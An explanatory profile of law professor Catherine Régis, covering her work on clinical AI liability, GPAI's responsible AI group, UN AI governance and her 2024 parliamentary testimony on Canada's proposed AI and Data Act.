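# Catherine Régis: AI law, health care regulation and international AI governance

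## From health law to AI at Université de Montréal and Mila

Catherine Régis is a professor of law at Université de Montréal who works on AI regulation. She began in health law, writing about how Quebec funds medical care and settles disputes over it, and turned to AI in the second half of the 2010s, as hospitals began trying it. She sat on the scientific committee for the Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI. In 2022 and 2023 she co-chaired an expert group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, and since December 2024 she has co-directed the research program of Canada's AI safety institute.

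### Posts and chairs

Régis studied law in Montréal, Sherbrooke and Toronto, where she earned her doctorate, and clinical ethics in Geneva, according to *Catherine Régis*, from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). CIFAR runs the research programs of Canada's national AI strategy, with money from governments and private donors. Long before her AI work, Régis served on the Quebec government's public health ethics committee until 2007 and on a consultation forum of the province's health and welfare commissioner until 2011, according to a biography, also titled *Catherine Régis*, on the website of her former research chair.

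Régis held a Canada Research Chair in health law and policy from 2013 to 2024. The federal government funds these chairs, and each holder stays on the university's staff and receives research money for a fixed term. A Canada CIFAR AI Chair works in much the same way, except that the money comes through CIFAR. She has held one, in AI and human rights, since 2023.

Her biographies differ on which chairs she currently holds. Science Summit's biography for its 2024 meeting listed both the health law chair and the CIFAR chair. By October 2026, Mila's page *Catherine Régis* no longer listed the health law chair. It listed the CIFAR chair and a newer one, the International Chair on Science Diplomacy and the Global Governance of AI. Science diplomacy means teaching scientists and diplomats to work together on policy. Régis is an associate academic member of Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence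 Institute, which is one of Canada's three national AI institutes. Her professorship remains in the law faculty.

From 2021 to 2023 she was also an associate vice-rector of the university, responsible for strategic planning and digital innovation. She left for IVADO, a consortium for AI research, training and knowledge transfer that Université de Montréal leads with Polytechnique Montréal, HEC Montréal, Université Laval and McGill. She has been IVADO's Director of Social Innovation and International Policy since January 2024. IVADO's *Catherine Régis appointed to the new position of Director of Social Innovation* (2023) lists her duties as bringing research results into use and building partnerships for responsible adoption.

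### Why health care led to AI

A hospital that buys diagnostic software has to deal with device regulation, privacy statutes, professional codes and malpractice law, whether or not the country has an AI act. Health lawyers therefore encounter AI early. Régis's list of *Publications* shows her move from health law toward AI. Her early chapters concern the allocation of health resources and mediation between patients and hospitals. In 2015 she was writing with Vincent Gautrais and Antoine Guilmain about the health system's "technological shift" and about games as health tools. In *Cybersanté*, Gautrais and Régis (2018) discussed lawyers' attempts to pin down digital health, which they describe in the subtitle as a field in full ferment.

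In *AI and Health Law* (2021), Régis and Colleen Flood, a health law scholar then at the University of Ottawa, gave the clearest reason for Régis's turn to AI. Canada governs health care through direct regulation, self-regulating professions and negligence law, and much of this varies by province. Régis and Flood argued that nobody had assessed whether this mixture encourages good AI and deters bad AI. A hospital may decide not to use a helpful tool if it can't tell what privacy law requires or who is liable when the tool makes a mistake. So although Régis is known for wanting more rules, she and Flood wanted reform partly to help useful AI get adopted.

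### The law that a clinical tool meets

Régis has done the most concrete of this work in Machine MD, a project she led with Flood, the computer scientist Anna Goldenberg and the law professor Teresa Scassa. They presented one real tool at a time to a few dozen experts. In October 2022, 36 people discussed software that Goldenberg and others had developed at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, to predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. *Machine MD* (Nunnelley, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the participants' views on the software.

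The unit sees about 100 arrests a year. Checking 30 beds every five minutes means more than three million checks a year, and Goldenberg expected about 30,000 false alarms. Although only about 1% of checks would be wrong, there would be about 300 false alarms for every real arrest, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The developers therefore broadened the tool, which now scores a child's risk of deteriorating over a two-hour window. The change has legal consequences because a court judging a doctor's response to the score has to know what the score was for.

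Before any of that, Health Canada, the federal regulator, licenses medical devices in four risk classes, based on factors such as intended use, invasiveness and the danger of a wrong diagnosis. In *Aspects juridiques de l'IA en santé*, a report for Quebec's health ministry, Régis, Beetz and colleagues (2022) found no rules specific to AI at the time. Health Canada applied its general procedure case by case, with non-binding guidance on software from 2019, and did not review tools that fell outside the definition of a device. Quebec's ministry separately certifies health software for security and compatibility with provincial records, so some products need both approvals. In *High-reward, high-risk technologies*, Corfmat, Martineau and Régis (2025) added that device rules are poorly suited to software that keeps changing after it reaches the market.

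The 2022 report that Régis co-wrote uses an invented case to discuss liability. A company sells a hospital a tool that reads medical images, and a doctor relies on it to decide whether a patient has a cancerous lesion. The reading is wrong, and so is the diagnosis. The patient might sue the doctor, in which case it matters whether the doctor understood the tool and should have mentioned it. The hospital might be at fault if it maintained the equipment badly or if a nurse or resident misused it. The company might be at fault if it built the algorithm carelessly or kept quiet about its risks. Régis had also contributed to the psychologist Carl-Maria Mörch's 2020 guidance on AI for mental health during the pandemic, which an older copy of Mila's *Catherine Régis* summarizes. Mörch presented four fictional cases to developers and researchers, each with its ethical problems, the relevant law,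 and possible remedies from a checklist on AI in mental health and suicide prevention.

Régis and colleagues did not say who would lose the cancer case. They had searched three legal databases on 3 February 2022 and found no Canadian judgment on AI in health care. Three years later, Corfmat and colleagues looked across several Western countries and still knew of no major ruling. They predicted that judges would at least require doctors to understand the tools they use.

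At the SickKids workshop, the law professor Vanessa Gruben applied ordinary negligence law to the cardiac tool. A doctor can be liable for following a bad score or for dismissing a good one, depending on what a reasonable practitioner would have done. A doctor who ignored every other sign and trusted the score alone would be exposed to liability, and if the tool became standard practice, a doctor who never used it might be too. Hospitals are liable for their nurses' negligence but usually not for that of physicians, because the law treats physicians as independent contractors. Developers have to warn users of risks, including those they discover after the sale, though they may try to shift the cost of liability by contract. Régis and her co-authors had already warned the ministry that a public hospital without AI expertise may sign away its protection in such contracts, while the vendor gets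 most of the benefit from patients' data.

Proof is the harder problem. A patient must show that a fault caused the harm, but when the model is opaque, it may be impossible to tell a software error from a doctor's error. The patient also has to know that the doctor used AI.

In Quebec, doctors must tell patients what a reasonable physician would disclose, and in the common-law provinces, what a reasonable patient would want to know. Audrey Ferron Parayre, who presented the law of consent at the workshop, thought that under both tests the duty to disclose the use of AI depends on whether it is material information, and found no consensus on that. France requires professionals by statute to tell patients. Quebec's 2021 privacy reform requires public bodies to inform people of decisions based exclusively on automated processing. Ferron Parayre read this as excluding the cardiac tool, since a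 physician still makes the decision. Régis and her co-authors had been less sure seven months earlier, because the legislature had not defined "automated processing" and the phrase might cover a human decision based on an automated result.

Régis was rapporteur for the workshop's group on consent, whose views were not necessarily her own. Many members thought the tool's risk was so low that it might not need specific consent. But they also thought patients might have a right to be asked if clinicians came to follow the score the way drivers follow Google Maps, even though they know they may ignore it. In the full session, one participant thought overstretched staff would almost certainly rely on the tool, and called the idea that busy doctors would weigh its output independently something of a myth. If that is right, having a "human in the loop" is a poor reason not to tell patients about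 the tool. Régis's 2022 report took a middle position. It said that patients should be told about significant risks of using an AI tool or of not using it, and that staff therefore need to know enough to explain them.

Régis's writing on patient data is more permissive than her chair in human rights might suggest. Privacy law generally requires an organization to state its purpose in advance and collect only the data needed for it, but machine learning developers want a great deal of data and often cannot say beforehand which of it will matter. Corfmat, Martineau and Régis concluded that legislators will probably have to revisit or relax these principles if they want AI to be widely used. The 2022 report also warned that heavy privacy duties could delay useful tools, but noted that patients may still be identifiable when anonymized datasets are combined.

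Discrimination law applies to clinical AI in principle. Under Quebec's charter, a claimant must show that a distinction based on a prohibited ground, such as ethnic origin, impairs a protected right, but does not have to show intent. An image tool trained on images of white skin that works less well on darker skin could clearly raise the issue, but a patient would need access to the model's data and parameters to prove it. Pierre-Luc Déziel of Université Laval proposed another legal argument at the workshop. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the prison service had breached its duty to use accurate information when it assessed an Indigenous offender with tools developed on non-Indigenous people. Canadian privacy laws all contain a similar accuracy principle, so a biased medical tool might breach them too, though no court had yet tested this analogy on a hospital. Régis's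 group also noted that the health system does not collect data on patients' ethnicity, so doctors have little means of knowing which patients a tool works well for.

### What doctors did with the tools

Régis has also worked on field research, whose results are hard to reconcile with some of the legal argument. In November 2018 the emergency department of a large Quebec teaching hospital began a trial of an AI questionnaire on a tablet. Patients typed in why they had come. The software identified the main complaint, chose each question based on the previous answer and produced a medical history, which a nurse or clerk printed for the doctor. For *Investigating the Barriers to Physician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2020), a team that included Petitgand, Motulsky and Régis interviewed five developers, five managers, seven physicians and three nurses, observed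 ten meetings and watched the tool in use for 15 hours.

Doctors often never saw the histories because the software could not exchange data with the hospital's records and overworked nurses did not always print them. The developers thought this was the main problem, but one nurse replied that they should ask what they themselves had done to improve the product. Physicians complained that the tool could handle a broken leg, but for patients with several problems, who made up most of the department's visitors, it listed symptoms without showing which ones mattered. The developers redesigned the printout, but the share of histories with annotations stayed at around 30%. Two physicians reported that a history had led them towards a wrong diagnosis, which they caught only by questioning the patient again. News of such errors spread, and some colleagues remained sceptical.

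The study covered only seven physicians in one department and did not measure the software's accuracy, so it cannot show how often the software misled anyone. Still, Petitgand and colleagues grouped the barriers under availability, usability and perceived usefulness, not legal uncertainty. A clearer statute would not have got the histories printed. The physicians mostly worked without the software, whereas some at the SickKids workshop feared that doctors would defer to such tools.

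That trial used an earlier generation of software. In *Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, a June 2026 study of Austrian physicians, 23 of the 44 who answered the questions on barriers already used AI. Half of the 44 said not having AI at their workplace was an obstacle, and 17 cited high costs. The sample is small, and breast imaging is a more orderly setting than an emergency room, so this is weak evidence that doctors' distrust has faded. But it does show that some physicians lack access to AI. Supply has also grown in Canada, where Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* describes a federally funded program that gave 10,000 primary care clinicians licences for AI scribes, which write up the notes of a visit.

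With Marie-Andrée Girard and Jean-Louis Denis, Régis also ran an anonymous web survey of 267 Quebec nurses and physicians about the law on working together. Only 30% of the physicians and 39% of the nurses correctly identified the activities that the law reserves to their own profession. For legal knowledge, 40% of the physicians turned to their insurers and 43% of the nurses to their regulatory body. The survey did not cover AI, but clinicians who misunderstand the rules on their ordinary work are unlikely to learn new legal duties concerning algorithms without help.

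Corfmat, Martineau and Régis put training first among their proposals. They also wanted each institution to have a committee of clinicians, engineers, ethicists, patients and a lawyer to approve new AI tools. The tools were to prompt reflection, for instance by alerting a doctor who enters unusual data. Members of the SickKids workshop had already doubted that every hospital has the money and skill to look after such systems, and the committee would add to that work. Alerts also have the problem Goldenberg described, that doctors stop reading them when they receive too many. Corfmat and her co-authors recognized this and asked for light alerts, but they didn't say how many would be acceptable.

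### The Montréal Declaration

Régis's first large AI project outside health care was the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2018 after public consultations. Its ten principles include well-being, autonomy, prudence and sustainable development. According to Mila, she helped draft it as a member of the scientific committee, so it is a joint text rather than a statement of her own position.

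Régis has since tried to put the Declaration into practice. In 2023 she and the lawyer Marco Laverdière published a report on the Declaration's website about how to govern professionals' use of AI in health and human relations. The report brings the Declaration's principles closer to codes of conduct, which a professional order can enforce against its members. When she was appointed to IVADO later that year, she said that putting the Declaration into operation was one of her aims.

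The Declaration is not binding. Corfmat and colleagues pointed out that people follow ethical principles voluntarily, without the sanctions that back legal rules. They were referring to companies that sell sleep and fitness apps outside the rules for medical devices and publish ethical charters that their customers are rarely qualified to check.

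## Co-chairing the Global Partnership on AI's responsible AI group, 2022 to 2023

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began as a Canadian proposal for an International Panel on AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review climate research for governments. France took up the idea, but the United States stayed out at first. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), the United States joined in 2020 partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC, so the founders changed the name. GPAI had 15 members at its launch in 2020 and 29 by 2024.

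A council of member governments set GPAI's priorities and approved its projects. Independent experts, some nominated by governments and others self-nominated, did the work in working groups. Centres in Montréal and Paris supported these groups, with the Montréal centre, CEIMIA, responsible for supporting the one on responsible AI. Like the Montréal Declaration, the group's reports were not binding. They gave the experts' opinions, and a government could ignore a report even if it had nominated the people who wrote it.

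The roster in GPAI's *Responsible AI* lists Régis as a member of the group when Amir Banifatemi of XPRIZE and Francesca Rossi of IBM co-chaired it. She then became co-chair with Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor of robotics, AI and ethics at Sorbonne University. The most precise dates for her term are those she gave Parliament, 2 January 2022 to December 2023, recorded in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2024). IVADO (2025) dated the term 2021 to 2023, while Mila's *Catherine Régis coprésidera les travaux du Groupe de travail sur l'IA responsable* (2022) gave 2024 as the expected end. In 2024 Science Summit listed her as an ordinary expert member.

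In Régis and Chatila's first year as co-chairs, the group had 64 experts from 25 countries, plus observers from bodies such as UNESCO. Women made up 40% of the members, and the co-chairs promised in GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022) to raise that share. They also wanted a better balance of professions, since 65% of members came from science, 25% from civil society and 10% from industry.

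The co-chairs also wanted more members from the Global South. In 2022 India had five experts, Mexico three, and Brazil and Argentina one each. New Zealand had six, and no African country had any.

### What the experts produced

The group had four projects in 2022, and Régis led none of them. Chatila led the climate project with Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society and Lee Tiedrich of Duke University. Régis had named human rights and inclusion as her priorities when she took office, and the GPAI council had ranked human rights third among its own. But the group had no project mainly about human rights until it proposed one on diversity and gender equality for 2023.

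Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder, and Alice Oh, a computer scientist at the Korean university KAIST, led the project on public-domain drug discovery. AI may help researchers find a new antibiotic, but no company will pay for the clinical trials if the drug won't earn much. The team therefore wanted governments to fund academic research on neglected diseases, then use public contracts to turn laboratory prototypes into industrial products. Governments would also offer financial incentives for trials of promising drugs whose markets were too small. The team wanted countries to align their rules so that a company could work under similar conditions in each, and it wanted low prices for poorer countries. A permanent non-profit organization would coordinate these efforts and manage internationally funded projects from discovery to manufacture.

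The team tested these ideas on public officials, companies and investors. Companies liked open data in principle, but often built their own datasets because existing ones did not suit their purpose. Venture capital firms want their money back sooner than drug development allows. The team also heard that poorer countries often contribute data without sharing in the benefits. That is a reason for international rules on prices and data, but it also shows how much the plan required of governments. The project was not among those the group planned to continue in 2023, and the archive in OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI* lists nothing from it after October 2022.

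The pandemic project lasted longer. Its leaders were Michael O'Sullivan of the University of Auckland, Margarita Sordo-Sanchez of Brigham and Women's Hospital and Paul Suetens of KU Leuven. During COVID-19, many teams had built models of how measures such as masks, testing, home isolation and border controls affect the spread of disease. Each team made its own assumptions, so a health ministry could get different answers from different teams. The project's solution was to combine several models and have software adjust their parameters until they matched the available data. The combined model would then estimate the effect of each measure, alone or with others. The team planned to add economic effects and test the method on data from sub-Saharan Africa.

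Five modelling groups had agreed to take part by late 2022. The experts published a report on the combined model in December 2023 and case studies a year later. They advised governments to bring modellers and decision makers closer together, to build a public supply of data and to correct policies as results came in. Adjusting a combined model to past data doesn't guarantee that it will forecast a new disease well.

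Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa studied recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees on social media. These systems learn from what a person has engaged with before, and Knott and Pedreschi's team worried that this might gradually move people towards harmful material. Outsiders can hardly check for this effect, and the team concluded in 2021 that the best methods for studying it were those the companies used internally. They therefore proposed that a company apply its own methods to questions of public interest, starting with terrorist and violent extremist content. This would protect the company's trade secrets and users' privacy.

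In 2022 the governments of the United States and New Zealand announced a pilot scheme of this kind with Twitter and Microsoft. It was to use software from OpenMined that protects personal data during analysis. Knott, Pedreschi and their colleagues welcomed the scheme but thought the companies had sent the wrong people to the talks, mostly lawyers and policy staff rather than the engineers who knew how the systems worked. Going into 2023, the team still had to find a company willing to do the full study, and the OECD's archive lists no results from such a study. The archive does list work on political hate speech during two Indian elections, in which people outside the companies labelled posts to train software that detects such speech. By 2024 the experts had also written a policy brief on how the EU's Digital Services Act, a binding law, could support public research on platforms. Turning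 to legislation made sense, because researchers who depend on a company's goodwill can lose their access whenever the company changes its mind.

One of the three new projects proposed for 2023 was a procurement sandbox, a simulated setting where officials at public bodies that buy AI could practise auditing a system and checking that it met the required standards. Régis had already warned that hospitals without AI expertise may sign bad contracts, a problem the sandbox would have addressed. The experts hoped to use the exercise to develop purchasing guidelines and benchmarks. The archive lists no separate report on the sandbox, so it's hard to tell how far the idea got. In 2024 the group did publish case studies of public registers of government algorithms in Chile, the EU and the UK, with recommendations on transparency.

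The climate team produced more, including 50 recommendations on using AI against climate change that it issued before Régis took office. In 2022 it worked with the OECD on ways to measure AI's environmental impact, and found that companies and governments collected too little data on it. The team also wrote a self-assessment for electricity companies that want to use AI to balance supply and demand. The diversity project did not publish its recommendations and policy guide until November 2024. Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila had also announced a toolkit for that year, according to IndiaAI's *Leveraging AI Potential By Ensuring Adoption of Responsible AI*.

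### Responsibility and generative AI

In a statement reproduced in the OECD's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2025), co-chairs Régis and Chatila wrote that "it is those that shape the AI tools who should take responsibility". They rejected the reading of "responsible AI" in which the software itself answers for what it does, because they feared that people, companies and governments could then blame the system and escape their own duties.

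The co-chairs' position fits how courts would handle the misread cancer scan in Régis's 2022 report, where the patient could sue the doctor, the hospital or the vendor but not the algorithm. It does not settle which of the three should pay. A vendor clearly shapes a diagnostic tool. The hospital that buys it and the doctor who relies on it shape it much less, but their mistakes can be just as harmful. The co-chairs named "people, governments and organizations" together and left the division of responsibility among them to law and ethics.

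Generative AI then changed what governments wanted from GPAI. The United States asked for a quick analysis of how systems that produce text and images would add to existing problems. In January 2023, two months after the group had presented its plans for the year, the chair of GPAI's wider expert body called together the co-chairs of the working groups and the support centres. The chair proposed a town hall on generative AI, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group* (2023).

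In July the responsible AI group published a proposal that developers of the most advanced models should have to provide a way of detecting their output before releasing them to the public. This was much firmer than the group's earlier requests for cooperation from social media companies, though a government would still have had to enforce it. The OECD, which hosts the partnership, credits the group's 2023 work on social media with influencing the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI, but does not identify any provision that the experts changed.

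### The merger with the OECD

GPAI's experts and governments had never agreed on what GPAI was for. Many experts thought they were joining to recommend policy, as the drug discovery team did. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that making policy was a job for governments, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. Brookings says this confusion frustrated experts and led to a shortage of useful results.

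The partnership also had problems with funding and control. Canada and France ran the two centres that organized the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership and found it nearly impossible to send money to a centre that belonged to another government. To attract countries, the founders had promised that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, and staff kept leaving as a result. Brookings puts the minimum funding for a new international body at five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

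GPAI joined the OECD's AI work in mid-2024, half a year after Régis's term ended. According to Brookings, GPAI kept its name and gained access to the OECD's steadier budget. Its experts were to join the OECD's existing network, and their work could now directly inform OECD recommendations. Together they had 44 member countries. Régis's former group finished its 2024 projects under the old arrangements, and the OECD notes that member governments did not approve those last reports.

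The merger dealt with the budget and gave the experts a clearer route to policymakers, but it did much less for poorer countries. Only six of the 44 members were outside the OECD's existing AI work, and although GPAI included India, Brazil and Senegal, most of the world's lower-income countries were still not members. Brookings considers the membership diverse enough and values a group small enough to act quickly. Trading breadth for speed is reasonable for drafting technical guidance, but it leaves the group with a weak basis for speaking on behalf of countries that are not members.

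### Régis's case for international coordination

Régis argued for international coordination on AI before members of Parliament in February 2024. She said that decisions about AI made abroad will affect every country, so Canada has to take part in them. She thought Canada still had influence because of its research and its role in creating GPAI, although it could not match the United States or China. She considered national law necessary for influence abroad, but thought it had to be combined with international standards, ethical rules and technical defences. She also saw a chance to share work on human rights, since the Council of Europe, the EU and UNESCO were all developing ways to assess how AI affects people's rights.

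Her publications from these years include a paper on AI and cities, co-written for Mila and UN-Habitat, the UN's agency for towns and cities, and *Missing Links in AI Governance* (2023), a UNESCO and Mila publication on the field's blind spots. Régis also edited *Human-Centered AI* (2024), a book for policymakers, auditors and users, with colleagues including the health policy scholar Jean-Louis Denis and the AI ethics specialist Maria Luciana Axente.

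Régis and Denis also co-chair HAICU, a laboratory of the U7+ Alliance of universities, according to the editors' biographies on the website of the bookseller Abbey's. The laboratory's founders wanted universities to develop common responses to AI with governments, companies and civil society, according to *HAICU*. Universities can keep working together when their governments fall out, but they cannot make a company comply with anything.

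Régis's chair in science diplomacy gives her a more direct route to officials. It belongs to a network of eight that Quebec's research funding agency created. She plans to study how scientists can help diplomats govern AI and how diplomats can use AI themselves. Quirion writes in *Quebec launches network of reseach chairs in science diplomacy* that the practical results are to include a regularly updated map of governance initiatives, policy briefs and training. Her partners include universities in Cameroon, Benin and Colombia, as well as Oxford, Cambridge and Bologna. That is a better start on including poorer countries than her GPAI group had in 2022, although a research partnership gives those countries a role in the studies but not in the decisions.

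Régis has applied this approach most fully to the United Nations. In September 2025 she spoke about the UN's new scientific panel on AI at a workshop in Montréal that she had organized with colleagues from Paris and Oxford (IVADO, *Shaping the Future of AI Regulation*, 2025). The General Assembly had created the panel three weeks earlier. Its 40 members review existing research and publish a yearly report meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. In effect, the UN was adopting the idea of an IPCC for AI, which Canada had first proposed.

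Régis argued, according to IVADO's summary, that science can influence governments even when they don't want to regulate. She pointed to the IPCC and to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, as evidence that scientists can affect global policy. She also recognized that a panel that checks everything carefully may report too late, and that consulting every region will take longer still. She warned of "hollow multilateralism", a strategy she attributed to autocratic governments. She wanted clearer rules on who counts as an expert, how members handle conflicts of interest and how the panel consults companies and civil society. She regretted that the panel's mandate leaves out military AI, where she thought the international community seemed powerless.

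Chatham House is more pessimistic about the whole enterprise. It sees no incentive for the United States to restrain its own AI companies and thinks rivalry with China makes cooperation nearly impossible. In its view, lasting rules may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing has become worse than coordinating. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) object instead to a single central body, because they think AI moves too fast for one. They would rather expand the existing networks of governments, standards organizations and experts.

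Régis's proposal is compatible with much of this. A scientific panel can work alongside other networks and publish without waiting for the United States and China to agree on a treaty. But the objection from Chatham House applies once governments have to act on the panel's findings. At the same workshop, Prud'homme also said that for many people in the Global South, the risks of large language models matter less than inequality and access to technology, so even a good scientific report may address the concerns of richer countries.

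According to Mila, the panel published its first preliminary report on 1 July 2026, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. This was less than a year after the resolution, which also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments can discuss the panel's findings in that forum, which is open to all UN member states, including those that were never members of GPAI.

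## The case for binding AI law in Canada, from the 2024 hearing to 2026

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-27, which combined a new privacy law for businesses with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a general law on commercial AI. AIDA's main duties applied to "high-impact systems", but the original text left the definition to later regulations. Companies and members of Parliament asked for a clearer one. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent amendments to the House of Commons industry committee. Régis testified on the amended bill on 5 February 2024.

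### What AIDA would have required

Champagne's letter, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the federal industry ministry, listed seven uses that would make a system high-impact. These were employment decisions, decisions about who gets a service and at what price, the use of biometric data to identify people or read their behaviour, the moderation and ranking of online content, health care and emergency services, court and tribunal decisions, and police work. Cabinet could change the list by regulation, but would first have to consider the effects on health, safety and human rights, and whether another law already covered the use.

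Before putting a high-impact system on the market, a company would have had to assess the harm that could come from its intended use and any other foreseeable use, reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and test whether its measures worked. It would also have had to build in features for human oversight and write a manual. Whoever then ran the system would have had to monitor it and publish a plain description of how they used it. If the system caused serious harm, they would have had to stop it until they had fixed the problem. The ministry meant this duty to include near misses, where only luck or outside help had prevented the harm.

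The amendments set separate duties for general-purpose systems, such as large language models. A third party had to check the developer's compliance before release, which the amendments did not require for high-impact systems. AIDA did not regulate the government's own use of AI, though it covered commercial products sold to police, courts and health authorities.

An AI and Data Commissioner inside the ministry would have enforced much of this. With reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, the commissioner could enter business premises, copy data, test systems or order an independent audit at the company's expense. But the minister kept the power to order a company to correct a violation or withdraw a system, and the commissioner could only recommend changes to a company's written rules for managing risk.

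### Why Régis wanted binding rules

Régis told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that she had believed for five years that Canada urgently needed a better legal framework for AI. She said this was also the first need to emerge from the public consultations for the Montréal Declaration. Canada already had a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI, but Régis thought companies could avoid such codes too easily, especially with so much money and power at stake.

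Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois suggested that this might happen because companies that ignore a code can still benefit from the good reputation of those that follow it. Brian Masse of the New Democrats had seen this with a voluntary right-to-repair agreement in the car industry, which some companies, including Tesla, long refused to sign. Yoshua Bengio, who testified alongside Régis, added that responsible companies bear costs that their rivals avoid, which puts every company under pressure to behave like the worst. Elissa Strome, who directs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, called the code an important first step but also wanted firmer rules. None of the four witnesses defended self-regulation.

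A law can also fail if breaking it costs companies little. Masse recalled that Canadian companies could once deduct up to half of some fines from their taxes, which made penalties a business expense. So it matters who can impose fines and how large they are, which Régis addressed separately.

She most liked the bill's *ex ante* measures, duties that a company must meet before it releases a product, because she didn't want Canadians to suffer the consequences first. Her work on health law strengthens this argument, since patients may be unable to prove that an opaque tool harmed them, and a duty to test the tool before sale does not depend on such proof.

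Bengio wanted the government to intervene even earlier, by requiring developers of the most capable systems to register them and demonstrate their safety before they finished training them. He proposed using the US threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at first to decide which systems to register, and letting regulators adjust it later. He also wanted some duties to apply immediately, because he expected the full regulations to take about two years.

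Unlike Bengio's proposal, Champagne's amendments did not require companies to show compliance during research and development. This matters little for a hospital tool, which puts patients at risk only once someone uses it on them. But a model that could help criminals build weapons or attack computer networks is dangerous if they steal it before release, and Bengio's proposal deals with that risk better than a duty that starts at sale.

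### A commissioner outside the ministry

The industry ministry funds AI and would also have policed it. Régis saw a conflict of interest, "real or apparent", and asked for a commissioner's office completely independent of the ministry. She suggested the commissioner should be able to impose fines and require corrections, and should have enough money and qualified staff. Under her proposal, members of the public could report problems directly. When the Conservative MP Brad Vis asked whether the office should report to Parliament, she was open to the idea and mentioned ombudsmen and the Competition Bureau as possible models.

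The amendments had already given the commissioner some protection. The minister could request an audit, but the commissioner had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds for one. Another clause weakened this protection by giving the minister the commissioner's powers whenever the post was vacant, so a minister who left it unfilled would have gained control of the audits.

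Bengio agreed that the regulator should not sit under a single ministry, least of all one whose mission is economic growth. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor then at McGill, also preferred an independent commissioner. His second choice was to move some of the powers to the separate tribunal that Bill C-27 created and put more experts on it.

Vis doubted that the federal government could regulate AI, because it had struggled to pay its own employees correctly. Strome proposed bringing in academics and industry specialists, while Bengio thought that non-governmental safety organizations could help before the government could build its own expertise. An independent office would not have solved this problem, because it would have had to hire from the same small pool of people.

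### Human rights assessments and the case of a triage system

Régis's other main proposal was that the law should explicitly require human rights impact assessments, in which a company studies how its system may affect the rights of individuals and groups. She suggested that companies could publish part of the results. She said that the AI race was real, but that "there can be no winner of the race to violate human rights". The amended bill required cabinet to consider human rights when it changed the list of high-impact uses, but Régis thought it was much less clear that companies had to consider them in their own assessments.

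Cofone addressed the same weakness through the bill's definition of harm, which covered physical, psychological and economic harm to individuals and damage to their property. If hiring software is biased, a rejected applicant can rarely tell whether the bias was the reason, but the pattern across a group is easier to see. He therefore wanted the act to recognize harm to groups and to people's dignity. He also wanted courts to be able to compensate victims, in addition to any fines from the regulator. Régis wanted assessments to cover groups too, but she did not propose private lawsuits. The two ideas would work well together, since a published assessment could give claimants some of the evidence they now struggle to get.

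To see what her changes would have added, suppose a Quebec hospital buys software from an Ontario company to rank emergency patients by urgency. The software ranks some patients too low because a disability makes it hard for them to describe their pain.

The health care class would probably have covered this system, since the guide attached to the minister's letter gives emergency-ward triage as an example. But the class excluded the uses that define a medical device, such as diagnosis, because Health Canada already reviews devices. Software that only sorts patients would therefore fall under AIDA, but it might not if it also estimated the chance of a heart attack. The drafting did not fully match the ministry's intention to keep medical devices out of all seven classes, because the class on services included software that decides whom to serve first and had no exception for devices.

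If AIDA had applied, the company would have had to look for biased output before the sale, reduce it and test the result. The hospital would have received a manual and a system that allowed human oversight. If a patient died and there was reason to suspect the ranking, whoever ran the system would have had to investigate and, if the system was at fault, switch it off and report to the commissioner. A public hospital that ran the software itself might have been exempt from these later duties, because AIDA covered only systems used in interprovincial or international trade.

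With Régis's changes, the company would also have had to examine the effect on patients' rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. It might have had to publish part of its findings, so that disability groups could learn of the weakness before anyone was hurt. Patients could have complained directly to a commissioner who could fine the company or order a correction. But AIDA already required a check for bias, so in this case Régis's changes would have helped more with publicity and enforcement than with finding the fault.

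They would have had no effect if the software counted as a medical device, so the cardiac tool from SickKids might well have fallen outside the act. Régis did not ask the committee to narrow that exclusion, although she co-wrote a criticism of the device rules the following year.

### Labels, persuasion and other laws

Garon asked how he could know that the man on the screen was really Bengio. Bengio wanted companies to be required to label AI-generated content, and he left it to Régis to say whether the bill did enough. She supported the minister's amendments on labelling because she thought confusion about what is real would spread distrust through society. The amendments required developers to make their best efforts to ensure people could recognize AI-generated text, images, audio and video, if necessary with free software.

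The Conservative MP Bernard Généreux objected that a scammer would not label a fake. Bengio accepted that criminals could use systems built elsewhere, but he expected that a legal duty would still push legitimate companies towards technical solutions, such as cameras that add an encrypted signature to genuine recordings. These signatures would not stop fraudulent phone calls, but they would help honest people prove that a recording is real.

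Garon also asked whether people could still meaningfully consent to advertising they hardly recognize as persuasion. Régis replied that persuading people was easier than ever, because companies can tailor messages to a person's history and data. She was even more concerned about children, and about adults who see only information that confirms their views. When Garon asked how to improve the bill, she pointed to provincial consumer protection and education from an early age, but did not suggest an amendment. Bengio proposed an outright ban on developing AI that can influence people better than a human can.

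Régis saw federal law as one part of a broader set of protections, some of which she expected the provinces to provide. On the day of the hearing, Quebec's innovation council released *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI"), a report on regulating AI that the provincial government had commissioned. It recommended, among other things, teaching people to think critically about how AI influences them. Relying on both levels of government is realistic in Canada, where the provinces run hospitals and schools, but a company may then have to follow several sets of rules.

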